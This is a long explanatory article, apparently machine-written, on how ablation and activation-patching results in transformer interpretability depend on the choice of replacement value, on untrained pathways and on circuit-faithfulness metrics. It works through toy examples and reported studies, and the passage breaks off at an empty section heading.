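# How far ablation results in neural networks depend on pathways that training never shaped

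## What does removing a component measure?

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. It supplies much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. If a language model stops naming the right person once researchers disable a certain part, that part was presumably involved in the naming. The inference is uncertain because the rest of the network keeps running in a condition that may never have occurred in training.

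### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which vary with the input. Training begins with random weights. A program runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that is large when the outputs are bad) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step over a very large number of examples, a process called gradient descent. The loss measures only what the network does in states that come up during training.

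Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a "residual stream", a running sum to which every layer adds its output:

final stream = token's starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

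The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work independently of one another. Each head copies information from some token positions to others and adds its result to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each position separately, using a wide row of simple units called neurons. The model's last step turns the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token.

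Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this additive structure is a large part of why transformers can be analysed piece by piece. However, a normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer uses it. The usual analysis treats the scale factor as fixed for a given input, but removing a term from the sum also changes that factor.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, which range from a whole layer down to an attention head, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space that doesn't line up with any one neuron. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and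 Saunders, 2024), the most studied circuit in any language model is the one that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for "indirect object identification". Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary".

Researchers usually find a circuit by working backwards from the output. In the procedure that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates, they overwrite the connections into the output, keep those that change the result when overwritten, and then repeat this for the components those connections came from.

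### Overwriting an activation

Nobody can simply take a head out of a transformer, because the later layers still expect a number in its place. An ablation therefore overwrites the component's output with a replacement value that carries no information about the current input. The common choices are:

- zero, a vector of zeros;
- an average, the component's mean activation over some set of inputs;
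- a value from another input, which the same component produced on a different text;
- an optimised constant, the one fixed value that harms the model's performance least.

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, for example, the outputs of an MLP layer. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace the new outputs with the saved ones, and check whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English, state a fact and concern a landmark's location, so the patch changes which landmark it is and little else. Writing zeros would also have removed what the prompts have in common. The terms are used loosely, and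 many papers, including the one by Miller and colleagues, count patching as a kind of ablation.

The quantity that comes out of such an experiment is an indirect effect. Let M(x) be the value that the component takes of its own accord on input x, and let Y(x, m) be the output score when the model runs on x with the component held at m. For another input x′,

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

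The formula subtracts the untouched run from the patched run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses this order. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same helpful component has a negative score in one paper and a positive score in the other. For an ablation, the replacement value takes the place of M(x′).

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In its standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness. Part of the drug's effect on health runs through the aspirin, and the analysis separates that part from the rest. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate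 step, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this increase is the total effect of changing the word. To find how much of that effect runs through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it has for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

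On sentences built to test gender bias in resolving pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

If overwriting a component breaks a behaviour, the component was necessary for it, at least on the inputs tested. To test sufficiency, researchers start from a corrupted prompt on which the behaviour is absent, restore one component to its clean value, and see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose components A and B feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either input is enough for C, corrupting only A has no effect because B still works, so an ablation study would miss A even though it contributes to the behaviour.

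*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects ablation to an old problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When several causes are each enough to produce the effect, removing any one of them leaves the effect in place, so none appears to be a cause. The paper argues that this redundancy is very common in neural networks, where many neurons in a layer act at once and some have similar effects.

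A successful restoration can also mislead. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the prediction because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not recover the prediction, even though the head is just as necessary.

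Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of average performance lost when the component is ablated, and sufficiency as the share that remains when everything else is ablated. For a whole circuit, the sufficiency score is close to faithfulness as most papers define it, although some definitions also require necessity. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the names task with everything outside their circuit replaced by averages. The circuit recovered 87% of the intact model's gap between the logits of the right and wrong names.

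That score is high, but it depends on the test procedure as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed details of the procedure, such as whether to overwrite whole components or only the connections between them, and got clearly different scores for the same circuit, some above 100%. A faithfulness test is also a very large ablation, since most of the network runs on substituted values while the circuit is tested.

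### The component and the remainder

An ablation compares an intact model with a damaged one. Because the stream is a sum, it is possible to write down what the difference consists of, leaving the normalisation step aside. On input x, let d(a) be what a component with activation a adds directly to the output score, and let r(x, a) be what everything else adds. The second quantity depends on a because later layers read what the component wrote. Replacing a by a new value b changes the score by

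[d(b) − d(a)] + [r(x, b) − r(x, a)]

The first bracket is the component's own contribution. The second is the reaction of the remainder. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws the same line, between a direct effect, which travels only along the straight path from component to output, and a total effect, which includes every change further on. (Confusingly, that paper reserves "indirect effect" for the second bracket, while the formula from mediation analysis covers both.)

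Both brackets are needed, because a component can matter only through its effect on later components. The head in the Nobel example adds nothing to the output directly and matters only through the neuron that reads it. For the reaction of the remainder, the measurement gives only the sum of two effects, that of later components losing an input they normally depend on and that of later components responding to a combination, x together with b, which training may never have produced.

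Suppose three models behave identically on every normal input. In each, the score is 5, with one head adding 3 directly and the rest of the network adding 2. When the head is zeroed in the first model, the rest of the network still adds 2, so the score drops by 3. In the second, a later head that is inactive on normal inputs becomes active and adds another 2.5, so the score drops by only 0.5. In the third, the altered stream disrupts the later layers, and the rest of the network contributes −2 instead of 2, so the score drops by 7. The head did the same job in all three models, and their training loss was the same, but a researcher using ablation would judge it important, negligible or indispensable depending on the model.

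Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two effects of replacing an activation. The replacement deletes information, which is what the researcher wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" the later layers. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one. Or it may conflict with what the other components carry, so that the model processes the input in a way it never processed a training input. Li and Janson write that activations of this second kind are "not necessarily regulated to lead to reasonable predictions". Their remedy is the optimised constant, which reduces spoofing as much as a fixed value can, though they concede that some may remain.

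The rest of the network does not always react strongly when a component is changed. When Vig and colleagues added up the effects of patching attention heads one at a time, the total came within about 11% of the effect of patching all the heads together, in every case they compared. So close a match would have been unlikely if the heads reacted strongly to changes in one another. But the replacement values came from a sentence that differed from the original by one pronoun, which keeps the network near states it normally enters. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when components are set to zero, or when a faithfulness test overwrites most of the model.

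### Analysing again and training again

When researchers report that an interpretability result varies "from run to run", they may mean that it varies under reanalysis or under retraining. In reanalysis, they keep the weights fixed and repeat the analysis with new prompts or different settings. Méloux and colleagues, for example, draw 100 resampled versions of a prompt set, search for a circuit with each, and measure how much the circuits overlap. In retraining, a new random seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data or both, so the analysis examines a different network. The word "seed" can appear in either context. The "cross-seed agreement" that Barez and colleagues recommend reporting concerns the seeds of the interpretability method, so the model can stay the same.

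With the same weights, prompt and replacement value, a network gives the same output every time, apart from rounding. If a later head happens to become active when another is zeroed, it will do so on every repetition, and the result will look reliable. Testing more prompts makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced the same reaction.

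What an ablation has to show therefore depends on the claim it supports, and at least three claims go under the same verb.

The claim "this model uses X here" concerns one input. It is in a sense the easiest kind of claim to test, since the indirect effect on a single prompt can be computed exactly. Vig and colleagues point out that a doctor never sees the same patient both with and without the drug, whereas a researcher can run a model under any intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arguing that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, because running the edited model shows what the edit does on that prompt but not whether it changed X and nothing else.

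The claim "this model uses X in general" is about an average over some population of inputs, which researchers estimate from a sample. Méloux and colleagues found that exact single-input scores vary widely even among prompts of the same type, so the average may describe few of them well. Miller and colleagues found the same with the names circuit, which matches the full model on average but differs greatly from it on many individual prompts. The average also applies only to the population sampled. In Joshi and colleagues' example, an intervention that changes how often a model refuses requests supports the claim that it has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that the edited part is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attempts to get round it. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in interpretability papers, adds that researchers who use patching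 tend to assume the targeted components account for every causal pathway. Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not state whether their circuit accounts for all of them.

"Models trained this way use X" is a claim about a population of training runs, so a study of one model has a sample size of one, however many prompts it uses. Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of the hope that such findings carry over to other models. Weak universality holds that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms. Strong universality, which has less support, holds that their internal representations also converge. Even if two models use the same algorithm, an ablation result from one may not carry over to the other. The second model may do the work in different heads, or in corresponding heads while the rest of the network responds differently to their removal.

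## How can training leave part of a network unshaped?

Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the loss on some training example. For a weight v, a loss L and a model output y, each example contributes

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂v

If the last factor is zero on every example, the loss never changes the weight. Such a weight can be part of an untrained pathway. This is a route to the output that responds to the state an ablation creates, even though the training loss never depended on that response.

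Pathways that training never shaped arise in at least three ways. A unit may stay inactive on all the training data, so it gets no gradient and keeps its initial weights. A connection may be a by-product of fitting many functions into the same weights. Or an ablation may give a well-trained part inputs outside the range it was trained on.

### A unit that never fires

Take a component that outputs a single number h, which lies between 2 and 3 on every training input and averages 2.5. The rest of the model computes

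output = w·h + v·ReLU(1 − h)

where ReLU, a very common building block, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The target is h itself, so training sets w to 1. Since 1 − h always lies between −2 and −1, the second unit never fires, and v keeps its random starting value. The numbers inside the unit, which determine where it switches on, don't move either, because small changes to them also leave the output as it was.

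Now a researcher zero-ablates the component on an input with h = 3. The intact output is 3. With h at 0 the first term vanishes, ReLU(1 − 0) equals 1, and the output is v. Five training runs that differ only in where v started give these results:

| v | Output after zero ablation | Drop under zero ablation | Drop under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
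| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

All five models agree on every training input, but their drops under zero ablation have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.79. In each run, the component's own contribution falls by 3, and the reaction of the rest of the network is v. Averaging over the runs recovers the 3 only because these starting values are symmetric around zero. A researcher with one model sees only one row of the table and can't tell which row it is.

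Mean ablation sets h to its average, 2.5. The second unit stays inactive at that value, so all five models show the same drop. The drop measures only how much it matters that h was 3 on this input instead of its average.

Weight decay also changes the picture. Many training recipes shrink each weight by a small fraction at every step, whatever its gradient. If the recipe shrinks v alone by 0.0001 per step for 20,000 steps, the share of the starting value that remains is

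(1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

and the standard deviation of the drops falls from 0.79 to 0.11. After only 2,000 steps, 82% of v would remain. Weight decay therefore removes this kind of randomness, but only if the recipe applies enough of it in total.

The same thing happens in real language models. Pythia, a family of open research models, has an embedding table with a few more rows than its vocabulary has tokens, because a rounder table size is convenient for the hardware. No text uses the extra rows, so the loss produces no gradient for them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared these rows in trained 160-million-parameter models with their values after the first training step. The rows differed only by a scaling factor, as weight decay would produce, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 (1 means identical direction).

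No ordinary prompt or ablation reaches those rows, so they are useful only as a clean demonstration. But an ablation can switch on a silent unit inside the network, which makes that unit a dormant pathway. Researchers have also planted dormant pathways on purpose to see whether interventions would activate them.

Exactly silent units are probably uncommon in current models, though. Many models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, which returns about −0.004 for an input of −3 and about −0.000000006 for −6. For such inputs, the gradient becomes tiny without reaching zero. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny but steady gradient can still move a weight. A unit may also fire early in training and fall silent later. Its weights then keep the values they had when it fell silent, apart from any weight decay.

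### Interference weights

A network can also contain connections that training changed only as a side effect. These arise because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input represented as a direction in activation space. The features' directions then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show the consequence in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers with a matrix W and then tries to restore them:

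x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the effective connection from feature j to feature i. Ideally every feature would connect only to itself. But a 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so many of the other entries, called interference weights, can't be zero. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from another random seed, the connections that performed the task were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They published this as an informal note and asked readers to place low confidence in it.

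In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained transformer. Their model, built at the AI company Anthropic, has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One table holds a vector of 256 numbers for each input token, and another holds one for each logit. The direct effect of a token on a logit is the dot product of their vectors, which the paper calls a virtual weight. So about 2.1 million numbers determine 16.8 million token-to-logit connections.

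In the paper's main example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

To judge such weights, Turner and colleagues measure two things. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's influence on the model's output probabilities, in whichever direction. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w that leads straight to a logit,

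effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p · (1 − p)

Here s is the activation at the start of the connection (1 if the token is present, 0 if not) and p is the probability that the model assigns to the token at the end. A large weight is therefore ineffective if p is close to zero whenever s is 1. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the probability of "utions".

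Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the researchers ablate the weight. A positive value means that the loss rises, so the weight was useful. On an example where "IN" is present and "utions" is not the right continuation, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

which is negative for any positive w. Since "utions" is never right after "IN", removing this weight can only lower the loss on the training data.

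The same formula explains why this weight is a by-product and not an untouched leftover like v. Its gradient isn't zero, because a slightly smaller weight would slightly lower the loss every time "IN" occurs. But gradient descent can change the virtual weight only by changing the vector for "IN" or the vector for "utions", and each of these takes part in thousands of other connections, many of them useful. Because p is so small, correcting the weight would bring little benefit, and the other connections have more influence on how the vectors change. Turner and colleagues see no reason why the weight would be this large if training had acted on the virtual weights directly. Weight decay wouldn't shrink this weight alone either, because it shrinks the shared vectors and with them the useful connections.

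To test how much all these by-products matter on ordinary text, Turner and colleagues rewrote the whole model as about 331 million virtual weights and removed them in order, starting with the least effective. The intact model's loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised it by 0.0107 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.0702. The most effective weights in their sample were all helpful, and the best had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. About 48% of a random sample of virtual weights lowered the loss at least slightly, so the less effective weights are not all noise.

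These figures describe connections in a model that is otherwise running normally. An ablation can change p, and with it the effect of a connection that other paths used to cancel. In the example, the logits are the sum of three paths: the direct one from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP. None of them ranks the right answer, "E", first. The direct path contributes most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" wins because all three give it a fairly high score. A researcher who zeroed both the attention and the MLP outputs would therefore see the model continue "ACETYLCHOLIN" with " Mrs", which would reveal little about what attention and the MLP do for this word. If interference weights in transformers vary with the seed as they did in the toy networks, another training run would produce a different nonsensical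 continuation.

### Trained parts outside their range

A part can receive gradients throughout training and still respond arbitrarily to an ablation. Suppose the rest of the model in the earlier example has this form instead:

output = a·h + b·ReLU(h − 1) + c

For h between 2 and 3, the unit is always on, so training adjusts all three weights. The output equals h whenever a + b = 1 and c = b. Many sets of weights (a, b, c) satisfy this, including (1, 0, 0), (⅔, ⅓, ⅓) and (0, 1, 1), and they all give the same output on every training input. When h is set to zero, the output is c, so zero-ablating h on an input where h = 3 lowers the output by 3, 2.67 or 2, respectively.

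The random start determines which solution training reaches. The gradients of a, b and c are always in the proportion h : (h − 1) : 1, so plain gradient descent changes each weight but keeps b + c − a at its initial value. This quantity doesn't affect the network's output on the training data. Weight decay would remove the dependence on the random start here too, by pulling every run towards the solution with the smallest weights, (⅔, ⅓, ⅓). The five runs would then agree on a drop of about 2.67, but only because of the decay, since the data fit a drop of 2 or 3 equally well. Consistency across training runs therefore doesn't prove that the loss shaped a response.

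Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, raise a related objection to methods that replace input tokens with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks. If training never included such inputs, they argue, the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the token contributed. They propose a condition called validity, which an intervention meets only if training covered the kind of altered state it creates. Their 8-billion-parameter model learns to fill in hidden tokens, so its training covers missing tokens. They require edits to internal variables to use values within the range observed in normal operation or values sampled during training.

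The range condition would rule out h = 0 in both examples above, but a value within the normal range can still produce the conflict with other components that Li and Janson describe.

### Equal on the training data, different elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave differently on other kinds of data, though practitioners often treat them as interchangeable. Even changing the random seed can cause such a difference without changing the held-out score. An ablation gives every layer after the edited one a different kind of data from what it received in training.

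More training data of the same sort doesn't help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove this for causal models with on–off variables in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. If two models fit all the observations but disagree on some fraction of the possible interventions, any method that chooses between them from observations alone will, in the worst case, be wrong on at least half that fraction on average. The bound depends on which situations occur in the data, not how often. In the example with v, a billion more inputs with h between 2 and 3 would leave v unchanged.

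Khanzadeh and colleagues also tested image classifiers on pictures of three digits in which the ink's hue varied with the size of the digit. After 60,000 training examples, the networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as a classifier using only hue would have. The held-out score did not reveal this.

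These cases differ from an ablation because an edited picture of a digit has a right answer, at least once someone decides that shape is what counts, while a language model with one head set to zero has no right output. Further training on edited pictures could therefore teach the networks to give the right answer, but ablation offers no such target. The drop of 4 in the first row of the table correctly measures the ablated model, but it does not measure the component's function.

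### How much of the initial weights survives?

The evidence suggests that some traces of the random start remain after training, but that ordinary behaviour depends on them less and less. If training overwrote all of these traces, untouched weights would hardly matter in practice.

Individual weights often keep their initial signs through training. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, tracked the weights of a small transformer during training and counted how many had changed sign. The share typically stayed well below the one half expected if final signs were unrelated to initial ones. A weight has to pass through zero to change sign, and small steps rarely take it there. Across models with about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models. Training can still shape a weight that keeps its sign, by giving it exactly the magnitude it needs.

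Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that untrained transformers predict some tokens far more often than others. Given random sequences of tokens, one GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token up to 10% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With a different seed, the most frequently predicted token changed. The researchers then trained a network on web text and compared its last hidden layer with that of its untrained version, again on random sequences. The correlation was small, but consistently higher than for a network that had started from another seed.

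The influence of the initial weights appears to fade on normal text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that differed only in their initial weights, using classifiers to tell which model had written a given text at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion training tokens. The initial weights had a marked influence early on, which gradually declined as the models saw more of the same data. This is consistent with the findings on random token sequences, which are unlike anything in the training data, if the influence of the initial weights survives mainly where the loss doesn't test it. But the two studies used different models and measures, so this is only a plausible reading.

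Experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another through unrelated data, give another sign of survival. Tang and colleagues trained student models on lists of numbers written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. Among Pythia models that shared their initial weights but not the order of their training data, 47% of students ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any control model. With a shared data order and different initial weights, the figure was 16%. In OLMo, a second family of models, the result was reversed, with 37% for shared initial weights and a different corpus and 48% for a shared corpus and different initial weights. How much shared initial weights matter evidently depends on how the models were trained.

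In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied how trained image classifiers depend on their initial weights. They multiplied the random initial weights by different factors and trained each network in the same way. With plain gradient descent on small batches of data and a low learning rate (the size of each step), all the networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images. On test images, accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left this gap essentially unchanged. The Adam optimizer reduced it to 4.3 percentage points without weight decay, and a standard recipe with larger steps, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed it.

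For weight decay, Das and colleagues relate the speed of this process to the decay coefficient multiplied by the sum of all learning rates. In the example with v, that product is 2, which gives the factor e^(−2). The product is more useful than the length of training for estimating how much of an untouched weight could be left.

Their result doesn't answer the question for ablations, because they measured accuracy on ordinary test images. Adam has no effect on a strictly silent unit, since a zero gradient is still zero after rescaling, and only weight decay changes the unit's weights. A training recipe can therefore make the initial weights irrelevant to every normal test while the network's response to zeroing a component still depends on them. Testing whether weight decay also makes attention heads more alike across training runs requires retraining.

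## Does it matter what is put in place of the removed component?

The choice of replacement value can determine whether a component looks important and whether a circuit looks faithful. Each value deletes different information and leaves the later layers in a different state. In the toy network with the silent unit, zero ablation caused a different drop in each training run, while mean ablation caused the same drop in all of them.

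### What each value removes

A head might write two signals on the names task. One indicates that a name comes next and is the same on every prompt of this kind. The other indicates which name it is and varies from prompt to prompt.

Zero ablation deletes both signals. It measures how the model performs when the head writes nothing, and it needs no data beyond the prompt. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that units that specialise in a task rarely rest at zero. If a head's output always includes some constant, the later layers adapted to that constant during training and have never run without it. Zeroing the head can therefore put the network in a state far from any that occurred in training.

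Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set, so the result depends on the set. An average over prompts that call for a name keeps the signal that a name comes next but blurs which name it is. The experiment then measures how much worse the model performs when the head stops distinguishing between those prompts. An average over general text would remove most of both signals. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts in which three different names each appeared once, separately at each token position. A mean usually keeps each number in the output within its normal range, but the component may never produce the mean itself. A head that writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages 0, which the later layers have never received from it.

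Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the one it produced on another prompt, drawn at random. Since the head does produce this value in normal use, only its combination with the rest of the prompt may be new. The head now signals "Susan" while the other components still carry information about John and Mary, so the experiment measures the effect of a wrong signal as well as the loss of the right one. Activation patching reduces this conflict by pairing each prompt with a similar one. Li and Janson consider this the main reason for its popularity, but they class it as only a partial ablation, because a value from a matched prompt still depends on the original prompt and may carry useful information about it.

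These values give different results even if the rest of the network doesn't react. Suppose the output is the component's value h plus something fixed, and the damage is the squared change in the output. If h has mean μ and variance σ², the average damage is

- zero: σ² + μ²
- mean: σ²
- resample: 2σ²

For h spread evenly between 2 and 3, these come to 6.33 for zeroing, 0.083 for replacing h with its mean, and 0.167 for resampling. Resampling does twice the damage of using the mean because the inserted value varies as well as the original one. Zeroing does far more damage because it also removes the constant part of h.

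Setting a component to zero sometimes does less damage than setting it to its mean. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in convolutional image classifiers by removing more and more feature maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern occurs. Zero did significantly less damage, so the researchers used it in all their other experiments. A likely reason is that these networks use ReLU, which makes zero the normal output where a pattern is absent, whereas setting the maps to their means adds a faint trace of every pattern at once. Whether zero or the mean is closer to a component's normal output depends on the architecture.

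### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson derive their replacement value from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without this component? Let Y(x, a) be the model's whole output on prompt x with the component held at a, and let Y(x) be the intact model's output. Optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( Y(x, a), Y(x) ) ]

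where L is the loss and the average E runs over the task's prompts. The target is the intact model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. There is no formula for a*, so the researchers start from the component's mean on the task and improve it by gradient descent.

Their argument for this constant concerns total ablations, in which the replacement value is independent of the prompt. Zero, mean and random resampling ablations are all total, so each removes all the information the component carried about the prompt. None can do less damage than a*. For a fixed value this is true by definition, and for a random one the expected loss is an average over constants, each at least as harmful as a*. Since all total ablations remove the same information, any difference in damage between them must come from the inserted values. In the example with h between 2 and 3, the best constant is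 the mean, so 6.25 of the 6.33 points of damage under zero ablation come from the choice of zero rather than from losing information about the input.

The excess was large for attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the names task. At the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this argument, most of the damage the older methods measured there was a side effect of the inserted value. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from patching with matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

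Although a* provably does the least damage, it may lie outside the values that the component normally takes, since nothing confines the search to them. An untrained pathway that happens to push the output in a helpful direction would make such a value look harmless. In the toy network, a silent unit with v = 2.5 would make zero exactly as good a replacement as the mean. Starting the search from the mean makes such a result less likely but doesn't exclude it. The constant is also fitted to one task, so a component's score can change with the prompts used for fitting.

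### Six choices behind one score

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in any test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to overwrite a component's whole output, a single connection or a complete path from input to output;
- which replacement value to write;
- whether to do so at every token position or only at some;
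- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

The seven earlier studies they compared used seven different combinations.

They then varied some of these choices for the names circuit, which had scored 87% in its original test. Overwriting connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered it, and so did intervening at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's description. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the test closest to that description gave a median score well over 100%.

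The score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the gap between the two names' logits over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the intact model's. Taking the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the intact model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The first method gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%. The second averages 75% and 500% and gives 288%. In the real data, some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

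Even the score of a fully ablated model depends on the replacement values. In another task, a model has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues overwrote the whole model with means, it was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they overwrote it with values from another prompt, it was right 0% of the time, because the athlete in the other prompt always played a different sport.

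One case from Miller and colleagues suggests that ablations with different replacement values can disagree without either being wrong. They studied a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm was known because a compiler had produced its weights. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only to know each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the value with zero removes the information, which makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had tested search methods that used resampling, but had treated the circuit under zero ablation as the right answer, so the methods appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement value for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

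They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the names circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name is needed, and mean ablation if they take that step as given and want to know how the model selects the name.

Later work has found effects at least as large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components of a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. An intact model contains components that lower the predicted token's logit, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes them, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The higher survival rate is therefore not evidence that zero is the better test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Llama model. On several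 languages, a comparison set of heads preserved accuracy better than the proposed circuit when everything else was set to zero, yet removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for circuits that complete Python documentation, overwriting every connection outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers used mean values instead, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while the circuit in a third still scored 0.92. They suggest that the replacement value matters more as more connections are overwritten. If so, faithfulness tests would be the kind of ablation most sensitive to the replacement value, because they overwrite most of the model.

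Results for smaller interventions are mixed. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and measured how much each mattered for recalling facts. The first MLP layer ranked first with zeros, means or values swapped in from another prompt. The paper's classification of two groups by whether they carry task content also held under both zero and mean ablation, although the effect sizes differed. By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested a ranking of heads by single ablations, intended to identify backup heads on the names task, and it scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. The most important component may well keep its place while the order further down changes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures this sensitivity by recomputing the effects of fixed sets of heads under removal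 and under patching in both directions.

### Contrast and level

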